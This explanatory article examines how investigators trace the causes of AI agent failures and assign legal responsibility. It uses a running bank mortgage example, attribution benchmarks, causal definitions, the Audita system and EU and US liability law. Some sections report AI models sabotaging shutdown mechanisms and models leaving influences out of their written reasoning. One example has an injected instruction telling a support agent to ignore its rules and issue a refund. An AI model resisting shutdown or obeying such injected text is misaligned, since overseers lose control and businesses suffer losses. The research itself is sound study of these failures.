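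In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded that decision less often when the information came through a tool or was only implied. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models to name the source of all relevant information narrowed a related gap in seven of them but widened it in four. So if an agent at the bank fetched an outdated policy page through a tool, its reasoning might never mention the page. The experiment tested preferences, so the size of the effect could differ for false facts.

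*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues against judging a model's reasoning by whether it mentions the hint. A model may mention a hint while checking an answer it had already reached, or omit one from reasoning that is otherwise faithful. This is a fair criticism of the percentages. It also means that an investigator can't prove whether the policy page mattered just by checking whether the model mentioned it.

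### Editing the scenario and running it again

A model's written reasoning is still a good source of possible explanations. *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, recommends drawing hypotheses from that reasoning and then testing them by changing the scenario. Because nobody knows the true cause in advance, the paper uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence.

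Karvonen and colleagues automated this approach with an agent that makes 5 to 15 edits per investigation, at a cost of one or two dollars. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program that called a function with the inputs 10 and 2. The function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. The program called the two inputs "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only one of 30 replies, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors. In another case, a model invented a file name because its system prompt included the instruction to write "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing.

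A model's behavior can have several causes. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used the product to spy on an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email. Replacing the surveillance material with routine content reduced this rate to zero, and removing only the ethical concerns reduced it to 35%. No other single edit had nearly as large an effect, although ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. Changing the country to Sweden made a difference only after the researchers had removed several stronger influences.

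### Why Gemini didn't shut down

Edits can also help show whether a failure has an alarming explanation or a mundane one. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. The models may have learned a tendency towards self-preservation, or they may have been given conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without being told which took priority.

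Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Partway through the problems, a message told the model that its next request for a problem would shut down the machine. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the scenario | Compliance |
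|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown instruction takes priority over all others | 100% |
| Same priority, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has finished the problems | 100% |

If self-preservation had been the main cause, the threat of replacement should have lowered compliance. If the conflict between instructions was the cause, compliance should have risen when the researchers ranked the instructions or removed the conflict, and it rose both times. The model's written reasoning also supported the conflict explanation. In the runs that failed despite the advance instruction, the model wrote about how to finish the problems or save the work, and it often considered that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

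The evidence for conflicting instructions is good, but the third version changed two things. It ranked the instructions, and it also told the model to keep requesting problems, because in some earlier runs the model had stopped without making the request, apparently to comply with the instructions. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clearing up that confusion. Testing a version with only one of the changes would have separated their effects.

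Palisade's own clarified instructions did not eliminate resistance to shutdown, and Google DeepMind confirmed that they worked less well than its own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, also found that the behaviour depended on the instruction's wording and placement. One critic replied to Google DeepMind that a model might still treat avoiding shutdown as useful for its task, and comply only because a clear instruction outweighs that. The figures fit this reading too. Google DeepMind says it hasn't ruled out self-preservation, but that this scenario provides little evidence for it.

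### Testing the bank's remaining errors

The bank can use the same approach on the wrong answers that remain after it corrects the policy page. The table lists three possible explanations and an edit that would test each.

| Possible explanation | Edit | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion: the model mishandles the comparison between "eighteen months" and "two years" | Write both periods in months | Fewer wrong answers |
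| Ambiguous instructions: the page says that the bank "normally" requires two years | Delete "normally" | Fewer wrong answers |
| A learned tendency to agree with what a customer seems to hope for | Have the customer say that she expects a refusal | Fewer wrong answers, and perhaps wrong refusals for applicants who qualify |

At a failure rate of 1%, each comparison would take thousands of runs, so the bank should first look for a version of the question that triggers the failure more often. It should also change something irrelevant, such as the greeting, to see how much that alone affects the failure rate.

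If deleting "normally" solves the problem, the bank can correct its own page. If the model instead errs toward the answer the customer seems to hope for, across many wordings and products, the bank can send those test cases to the provider and ask whether an earlier checkpoint gives the same answers.

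## Dividing causal responsibility among several agents and people

The tests so far looked for the faulty part of a single assistant. Many companies now divide a task among several agents, which pass work to one another and to staff, so a harmful outcome can depend on more than one agent or person.

Suppose the bank replaces its mortgage assistant with three agents. A planner picks the rules that apply to a question, a writer drafts the reply, and a checker later compares the customer's application with the underwriters' requirements. The planner wrongly picks the rules for salaried applicants. The writer applies those rules correctly and tells the self-employed customer that she qualifies. After she has paid the fee, the checker reports that her accounts don't cover two years. The checker's report is the log's first visible sign of a problem, although the checker worked correctly and the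 writer reasonably relied on the planner's choice of rules.

Blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause", writes Jarmak (2026) in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, which advises reviewers to look for the first upstream failure. For each suspect step, reviewers ask whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way if that step had been right and everything before it had stayed the same. If the planner had picked the correct rules, the writer would have said no, so the planner's choice is a plausible cause. If the log doesn't contain enough to tell, Jarmak advises leaving the cause open.

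Automated tools, like hasty reviewers, tend to blame a later step for an earlier error, because later steps inherit the error and often look worse. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this effect downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* In one run they describe, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page and spent later steps trying and failing to recover. A tool that scores each step separately tends to pick one of those recovery attempts instead of the click.

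### The Who&When study

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turned this search into a standard test. Its Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and engineers built the other by hand.

The goal of the test is to find the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. Nobody reran the systems with the mistakes corrected, so the labels are expert judgements about what would have happened. The definition also assumes that every later step goes right after the correction. If two agents each make a fatal mistake in the same run, the label therefore covers only the first agent's mistake.

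Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the errors. Its best results for agents and for steps, which people often quote together, came from different methods. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but found the decisive step in only 8.7%, less than the 11.6% expected from random guesses. When it read the log one step at a time, it found the decisive step in 14.2% of cases but named the right agent in only 32.1%.

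The totals for each agent were more reliable. In the hand-built system, all three methods tested correctly identified the agent that made the largest number of decisive errors. This result could help an engineer decide which agent to repair first, but it is a poor basis for blaming an agent for one customer's loss.

### Better results since 2025

Newer models and methods have raised these scores considerably. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and tracking text that recurs in several steps. The judge, the language model that assigns the blame, reads those steps in detail and the rest only in outline. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error spread and where agents got stuck in a loop. It then asks a model whether repairing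 each of up to four suspect steps would have prevented the failure, but doesn't rerun the system to test the answers.

The table combines the results for all 184 Who&When runs.

| Method and model | Judge saw the correct answer | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once, GPT-4o | Yes | 54.6% | 10.2% |
| Whole log at once, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
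| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | No | 69.0% | 44.6% |

A newer model and a better method both raise the scores, but the method matters more for finding the exact step. Liao and colleagues' method, using GPT-4o, found it in 44.6% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found it in 28.3% when reading the whole log at once. The bank could usually give the judge the correct answer, because its underwriters know the current rule by the time a customer complains.

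Long runs are still much harder. Luo and colleagues also tested their method on 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps, this time without correct answers. Its best score for the exact step was 23.6%, and its guesses were off by about 35 steps on average.

Scores are much higher on tests with planted errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes one such test, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. Its developers added one error to a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed, so they know the cause. The method in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 90.9% of the 6,257 text-based runs. When trained and tested on 218 natural failures, the same method found only 27.1%.

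*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) offers a likely explanation for part of this gap. In two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, a simple classifier that read the reasoning at each step in isolation found 95% and 100% of the planted errors. In one of these systems, the agent recorded no reasoning after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on that system's labels scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no such training, didn't rely on this shortcut but found only 56% to 59% of the errors.

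Duan and colleagues' method also scores each step by its wording. It still found 86.8% of the planted errors after the researchers hid the content words and the task, which suggests that it relies heavily on traces left by planting the errors.

Judges also struggle when several agents are at fault. In a test that asks for every faulty agent in a conversation, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of cases. On a measure that gives partial credit, it scored 50.0%, compared with 49.2% for blaming every agent.

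An investigator can still use these tools to make a shortlist of possible causes. On 126 natural failures, Duan and colleagues' method put the labelled error among its top three candidates 77.8% of the time, compared with 34.6% for a random choice. The investigator then has to test whether each candidate caused the failure, which requires a definition of cause.

### Where the but-for test breaks down

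The usual starting point is but-for causation, under which an event caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This test works well when a single mistake leads to the harm, but gives wrong or unhelpful answers in some common situations.

Suppose the old policy page and the edited system prompt had been redundant causes, meaning that each was enough on its own to produce the wrong yes. Correcting only one of them would not have changed the answer. Under the but-for test, neither counts as a cause, although together they fully explain the answer.

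In a case of pre-emption, one cause takes effect before another can. Suppose the bank had also scheduled an email for the next morning telling the customer that she qualified. She paid the fee on the afternoon of 14 May because of the assistant's reply. Without the reply, she would have paid the next day because of the email. Under the but-for test, the reply therefore does not count as a cause of the payment, even though she acted on it before the email arrived.

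The test counts too many omissions as causes. The skipped review is a cause if a proper review would have stopped the fee, but the inaction of every colleague who could have phoned the customer is also a cause, whether or not phoning was their job.

### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern addressed redundancy and pre-emption in a modified version of a definition he had developed with Judea Pearl. Du and Chen apply it to groups of agents. An investigator first lists the events that could have gone differently. An event, or a group of events, is then an actual cause of the harm if it meets these conditions:

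- the event and the harm both happened;
- changing the event would have prevented the harm, while some chosen set of other facts stayed exactly as it was;
- no smaller part of the event would pass the same test.

In the email example, the investigator holds fixed that the email played no part in the payment. Under that condition, the customer wouldn't have paid without the assistant's reply, so the reply is a cause. In the redundancy example, the page and the prompt edit together form one cause, because changing both prevents the yes but changing only one does not. The definition doesn't settle which omissions belong on the list. Du and Chen include an omission only if someone had a duty to act.

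Hana Chockler and Halpern added a score, the degree of responsibility:

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before this factor would decide the outcome. Suppose eleven people vote and the result is 6 to 5. Any member of the majority could have reversed the result alone, so $k = 0$ and each of the six scores 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one person's vote became decisive, so $k = 5$ and each voter scores 1/6.

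The table applies the score to simplified versions of the mortgage case.

| Assumed facts | Scores |
|---|---|
| The old rule produced the yes, and a review would have caught it | Old rule 1, skipped review 1 |
| The old rule and the prompt edit were each enough to produce the yes | Old rule 1/2, prompt edit 1/2 |
| The old rule produced the yes, and the loan officer would have checked it against the same old rule | Old rule 1, skipped review 0 |

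A score of 1 means that changing that factor alone would have prevented the harm. The scores aren't shares of blame, since they add up to 2 in the top row and to 6 in the 6 to 5 vote. A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the loan officer should repay the whole fee.

The table also assumes that each factor's effect is certain, but an investigator working with a language model usually has to measure changes in probability. In the bank's replays, for example, the old page only raised the rate of wrong answers from 1% to 6%.

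### Rerunning a decision with Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, June 2026) measures such changes one step at a time. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund the money, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call carries out the harmful action, but the agent decided on it one step earlier.

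To test a step, the program keeps all earlier steps as recorded and reruns the same model to get a new decision at that step. The run then continues with new decisions. The program repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original result.

Redoing an early step also redoes every later decision, which can make a harmless step look like a cause. Suppose only the decision to refund matters, and the model gets it wrong 40% of the time. Redoing the order look-up makes the model decide about the refund again, so bad outcomes fall from 100% to 40%. Redoing the refund decision also lowers them to 40%, while redoing the later tool call leaves them at 100%. Shah therefore picks the latest step that still has a statistically clear effect and calls it the point of commitment.

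This rule can pick a different agent than Who&When's earliest-error rule would. Suppose the bank's writer would notice the planner's mistake in one rerun out of five. Redoing the writer's step would rescue some runs, so Shah's rule would pick the writer, while the earliest-error rule would pick the planner. The planner started the failure and the writer had the last chance to stop it. Both facts are useful for repairs, but a report that names only one "responsible agent" should state which rule it used.

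Shah uses a second calculation, the Shapley value, for failures that require several mistakes. It adds the recorded steps back in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the chance of failure. In one artificial test, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and each went wrong 30% of the time when the program redid it. With both steps redone, the chance of failure was 9%. Restoring one recorded mistake raised it to 30%, and restoring both raised it to 100%. The correct value for each step is therefore

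$$\frac{(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)}{2} = 0.455$$

The program estimated Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. Shapley values add up to the total effect, here 0.91, whereas Chockler and Halpern's method would give each mistake a score of 1, because correcting either one would have prevented the failure. A Shapley value is still only a share of the effect, since the calculation doesn't account for whether anyone had a duty to act differently.

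Shah checked the method only on small artificial systems with known causes, so its accuracy on real failures is unknown. The demonstrations also used simulated tools.

### How Audita reaches a verdict

Du and Chen published Audita in August 2026 for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors whose owners may blame one another after an accident. It combines a protected record with the causal definitions above:

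1. Every participant signs its messages. Each message cites the earlier messages it acts on and states the effect it should have.
2. An investigator defines the harm as a condition that software can check, such as a robot coming too close to a worker. The software then collects every message that leads to the harm through a chain of citations, along with any required actions that nobody took.
3. A production gate discards a command if its intended effect never happened or never contributed to the harm. This handles pre-emption before any scoring begins.
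4. The software searches for the smallest sets of actions and omissions that would have prevented the harm if they had been different. Each participant gets the highest score from any set that includes one of its actions or omissions.
5. The software reruns the events without each suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a preset margin.
6. It compares each participant's conduct with a list of registered duties.

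Each added suspect roughly doubles the time the search in step 4 takes. The search took 0.9 seconds with eight suspects and 62 seconds with fourteen, which is fast enough for a case like the bank's.

Audita reports involvement separately from culpability. A participant is involved if its conduct helped cause the harm, and culpable only if that conduct also breached a registered duty. The distinction matters because a malicious participant can make an innocent one a cause. For example, a contractor could program a bank's payment agent to overcharge customers only after a particular loan officer sends a message. The overcharge would not happen without the officer's routine message, so the officer is a but-for cause. Du and Chen simulated 600 attacks of this kind. The innocent participant had an involvement score of 1 in every case, but Audita never found it culpable.

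The same rule protects participants who make honest mistakes. In the three-agent example, the writer was involved in the wrong answer but followed its instructions, so Audita would not find it culpable. Du and Chen prove that, where honest mistakes are possible, no standard based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm.

### Audita's tests and the performance of judges

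Du and Chen first tested Audita on a group of agents that solved school maths problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted faults and studied 145 failures. In 138 of them, a solver's mistake and the aggregator's failure to correct it were joint causes, so a judge that named only one cause would miss the other.

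They also built CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot incidents based on patterns in 42 public accident records. It covers redundancy, pre-emption, omission and chains of delegation. The table shows each method's error, the total difference between its responsibility scores and the correct ones.

| Method | Maths problems | Robot incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita without the list of duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
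| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Rerunning one step at a time, as Shah does | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Language model as judge, whole log at once | 0.589 | 0.303 |

On the maths problems, a version of Audita that never saw the correct answers did slightly better still, with an error of 0.159. But the correct scores come from the same definitions of cause and duty that Audita uses, so its perfect result on the robot incidents shows that the software applies those definitions accurately but doesn't show that they fit real accidents. Most of Audita's lead also comes from the list of duties. With the smallest model tested on the maths problems, Shapley values were more accurate than Audita, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111.

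In 300 simulated accidents that nobody had caused, the judges blamed someone every time, even when the prompt offered "none" as an answer. In another 74, a robot struck a maintenance worker because a participant had not sent a required stop command. The judges blamed an innocent participant in 67% to 100% of runs unless the prompt listed the one who had not sent the command as a suspect. If the bank asks a language model who was to blame, it should list the loan officer as a suspect, because the officer's skipped review may have left no entry in the log. Du and Chen's main judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, and newer ones may do better.

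Audita loses its advantage when nobody can rerun the events. On the Who&When logs, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, while the same language model used as an ordinary judge did so in 41.3% to 51.1%, depending on how it read the log.

### When Audita's assumptions fail

Audita's guarantees hold only if investigators can rerun the system exactly, all influence passes through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key. If someone stole the loan officer's key, Audita would attribute the thief's messages to the officer.

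With a hosted model, exact reruns are impossible and Audita has to rely on statistics. Suppose the investigator runs each condition $n$ times and accepts a probability $\alpha$ of naming a false cause. Audita then reports a cause only if the observed fall in risk is at least

$$\delta + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the preset margin. With 200 runs in each condition and $\alpha$ at 5%, the second term alone is 21 percentage points. The bank's replays showed a fall of only 5 points after it corrected the policy page, so Audita would not report the page as a cause. Even with a margin close to zero, the bank would need about 3,500 runs in each condition. The ordinary significance test found the same gap convincing after 200 runs because it uses a less cautious calculation. When Audita leaves a suspect out of its report on a hosted model, the reason may simply be too few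 runs.

To test how the audit handles influence outside the log, Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the recorded channel. The audit then missed 0.157 of the responsibility, but it never assigned too much to anyone in 1,200 trials. An unrecorded excuse could be more damaging. If a manager told loan officers by phone to skip their reviews, the log would show the missed reviews but not the instruction, so the audit would find the officers in breach and miss the manager.

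Citations can also be wrong. Audita rejects a command that cites nothing, but it can't check whether an agent cited the messages that influenced it. Language models often leave such influences out of their written reasoning, so investigators should expect agents to leave them out of citations too.

The verdict depends most heavily on the list of duties. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the causal facts, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. If the bank never gave anyone the job of keeping the policy page current, Audita would find no breach. The missing update wouldn't get a causal score either, because the software includes an omission only when a duty required the action. A company that writes down few duties would therefore tend to receive fewer findings against its staff. To avoid this, an investigator can list every safeguard that could have stopped the harm,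 including those assigned to nobody, and test the effect of each one separately.

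## Moving from cause to legal and moral fault

Once the bank knows what caused the wrong answer, it still has to work out who owes the customer money and whether anyone deserves blame. Courts usually decide who owes money through a negligence claim, in which the customer argues that somebody was careless, or a product-defect claim, in which she argues that the product was unsafe. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took all reasonable care.

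### What a negligence claim requires

A claimant in negligence has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and harm. The table shows which of the bank's records are relevant to each.

| Element | What the customer has to show | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The bank owed her reasonable care over what its assistant told her | Where the assistant appeared, what the bank said it was for, and any warning beside it |
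| Breach | The bank took less care than a reasonable bank would | The policy page's update history, test cases, approvals, waivers and earlier complaints |
| Causation | She would have kept her money if the bank had taken care | The reply, the retrieved passages, the replays and the time of payment |
| Harm | She lost something the law compensates | The receipt for the fee |

A claimant may need very few records. Jake Moffatt, who won the 2024 case against Air Canada, had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's advice. The airline relied on its fare terms but did not give the tribunal the relevant part. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it.

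Breach is often the hardest element to judge. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test, under which a person is careless to omit a precaution if

$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose 2,000 self-employed customers ask the assistant about eligibility each year, and each customer it misleads loses a \$400 fee. In the replays the old page added about five wrong answers per hundred, which would cost customers about \$40,000 a year. If a monthly check of the policy pages costs \$5,000 a year, the bank should have done it. Even at the low end of the confidence interval for the page's effect, the loss would be about \$11,000. Courts seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, but they weigh the same factors.

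### The bank, the provider and the loan officer

The customer's claim against the bank is strong. The old page stayed in the retrieval store for six weeks after the bank replaced it, and the bank invited her to rely on the answer.

Her claim against the provider is much weaker. She has no contract with it, and many courts restrict negligence claims between strangers when the only loss is money. The model gave wrong answers in about 1% of runs with the current page, but the bank chose to use a model that makes some mistakes. The provider would be in a worse position if its records showed that it knew about a serving fault that spring and told nobody. The bank can also claim against the provider under their contract. The result will depend on what the provider promised about accuracy and notice of changes.

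The loan officer broke the bank's procedure, but this caused the loss only if a proper review would have caught the error. Employers normally have to pay for their employees' carelessness at work, so the customer has little reason to sue the officer. The bank may still want to discipline the officer, but it should look at the workload first. If the bank assigned 300 replies a day and a proper review takes two minutes, the reviews alone would fill ten hours. The manager who set that target would then be more at fault than the officer.

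### How certain a court has to be about the cause

In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. The bank's replays suggested that the old page caused at least 50 of every 60 wrong answers, or about 83%.

Some American courts use similar reasoning in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. They ask whether exposure more than doubled the risk, because above that point more than half of the cases among exposed people are due to the exposure. The old page multiplied the risk by six. An opposing expert would reply that the 95% interval for the share of cases due to the page starts at about a quarter, which is below half.

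The conversation itself could settle the matter. A court would hardly need the statistics if the assistant told her that one year of accounts was enough and only the old page contained that rule.

As in *Moffatt*, the customer can win without this finding, but the bank needs it to recover the money from the contractor who ignored a failed update.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

In a product-defect claim, the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Lawyers long disputed whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, now expressly includes software as a product. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

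The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December in the original text. Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985.

The mortgage customer could not have used the new rules even if the bank had launched its assistant later. The rules cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for work. They also cover losses that follow from such damage, but not a wasted fee on its own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell AI agents under their own brands, which will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

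Suppose instead that the bank launches an agent in January 2027 to sort customers' documents, and the agent wipes one customer's folder. She can claim for her family photographs but not for her business accounts. The bank counts as a manufacturer because it puts its name on the agent. The model's provider can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, unless it proves that the defect came from the bank's design or instructions. A log of the assembled prompt would be central evidence on that point.

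The customer can pursue either company for the whole amount, and neither can use its terms and conditions to exclude the claim. The directive does not make the loan officer liable, and a mistake by an outsider would not reduce what the companies owe.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they released the product. The directive removes this defence for software updates under the manufacturer's control, so the bank couldn't argue that it sold a safe agent and made it defective later by editing the system prompt.

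### When a company withholds evidence or nobody can explain it

Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence is a 200-step trace. If proof is still missing, the court must presume some elements in the claimant's favour.

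| Situation | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The bank refuses to hand over the agent's trace |
| The product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | The agent lacks a backup that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | The customer asked the agent to rename a folder and it deleted the contents |
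| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | The agent has a known deletion bug, and files are missing |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | The trace is complete, but no expert can explain the model's choice |

The defendant can rebut every presumption. A company with complete traces and a pinned system is best able to do so, which gives companies a financial reason to keep good records.

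The time limits weaken that incentive. A claimant has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible, and the right usually lasts ten years from the product's launch. But the AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the text doesn't make clear whether a company that deleted a trace on schedule has failed to disclose it. If courts decide that it hasn't, the claimant will have to rely on the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult, and show that a defect was likely. Companies would then have a reason to keep as little as the law allows.

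### National laws and the abandoned AI proposal

EU countries have to write the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. According to a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve more had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. An injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has adopted it, so a delay can leave her without the new presumptions.

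The national versions also differ on evidence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) compares two drafts. Denmark's would let a court order a company to compile new documents from information it already holds. Finland's draft limits orders to how a company presents existing evidence, and rules out fines. An investigator might therefore get a readable reconstruction of an agent's run in Denmark but only the raw files in Finland. However, Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden word the "excessive difficulties" test less strictly, so claimants there may obtain a presumption more easily.

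A separate proposal would have helped people bring fault-based claims over AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, its main tools were court requests for evidence from AI providers and a presumption of causation under certain conditions. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it on 6 October 2025 because it saw little chance of agreement among governments. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal was already in trouble before the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation in Paris in February 2025.

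The withdrawal matters for the mortgage customer because her claim is about carelessness and lost money, which the product rules don't cover. She has to rely on ordinary national law to get evidence from the bank.

Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving the rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly tells companies what to do and lets authorities penalise them, and it doesn't give injured people compensation. The Greens also want liability to cover testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links this concern to recent incidents with AI agents. The product directive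 probably leaves a gap there, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving it never put the product on the market or into service.

### The American position

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so claimants rely mainly on state law. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law, but it lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't by itself abolish a state's negligence law.

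Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post. Courts have not yet resolved whether it also protects a company from claims over text that its own model wrote, or whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old user, but only insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

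Eight state attorneys general also filed complaints against OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states may now consider similar claims in parallel and could reach different results.

American product law would help the mortgage customer little more than European law, since it also generally excludes purely financial losses. She would do better to claim negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did in Canada, or to use a state consumer-protection law.

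### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and looked down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the data the car had recorded, and the company said it couldn't find the key file. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a security researcher working for the plaintiffs had recovered the data from the car's own computer. The data showed that the car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes. Tesla then located its copy and denied having hidden it on purpose.

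A federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It ordered the company to pay about \$243 million, including \$200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had blamed McGee alone and said it would appeal. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can say how much the recovered file affected the verdict, but it let the plaintiffs examine what the car had detected without relying on Tesla's account. Customers of a hosted chatbot have no such second copy unless they saved the conversation themselves.

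The jury's percentages divide legal responsibility and must add up to 100%, unlike the degrees of causal responsibility that Chockler and Halpern defined.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, drawing on conversations they found on the phone of their 16-year-old son, Adam, after he died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had evaded its safeguards in breach of its terms, and that the full record showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts come from the parties' pleadings, not from court findings.

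The moderation log could be the most important record for deciding whether there was a breach. If it contains those flags, it would show what OpenAI's systems detected and when, but it would not show whether a different response would have saved him. That question is much harder to answer here than in the mortgage case, because nobody can replay a person's life with one reply changed.

Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced more suits in October. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and two concern adults who say that ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. The group expects the suits to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, where the claims include defective design and negligence.

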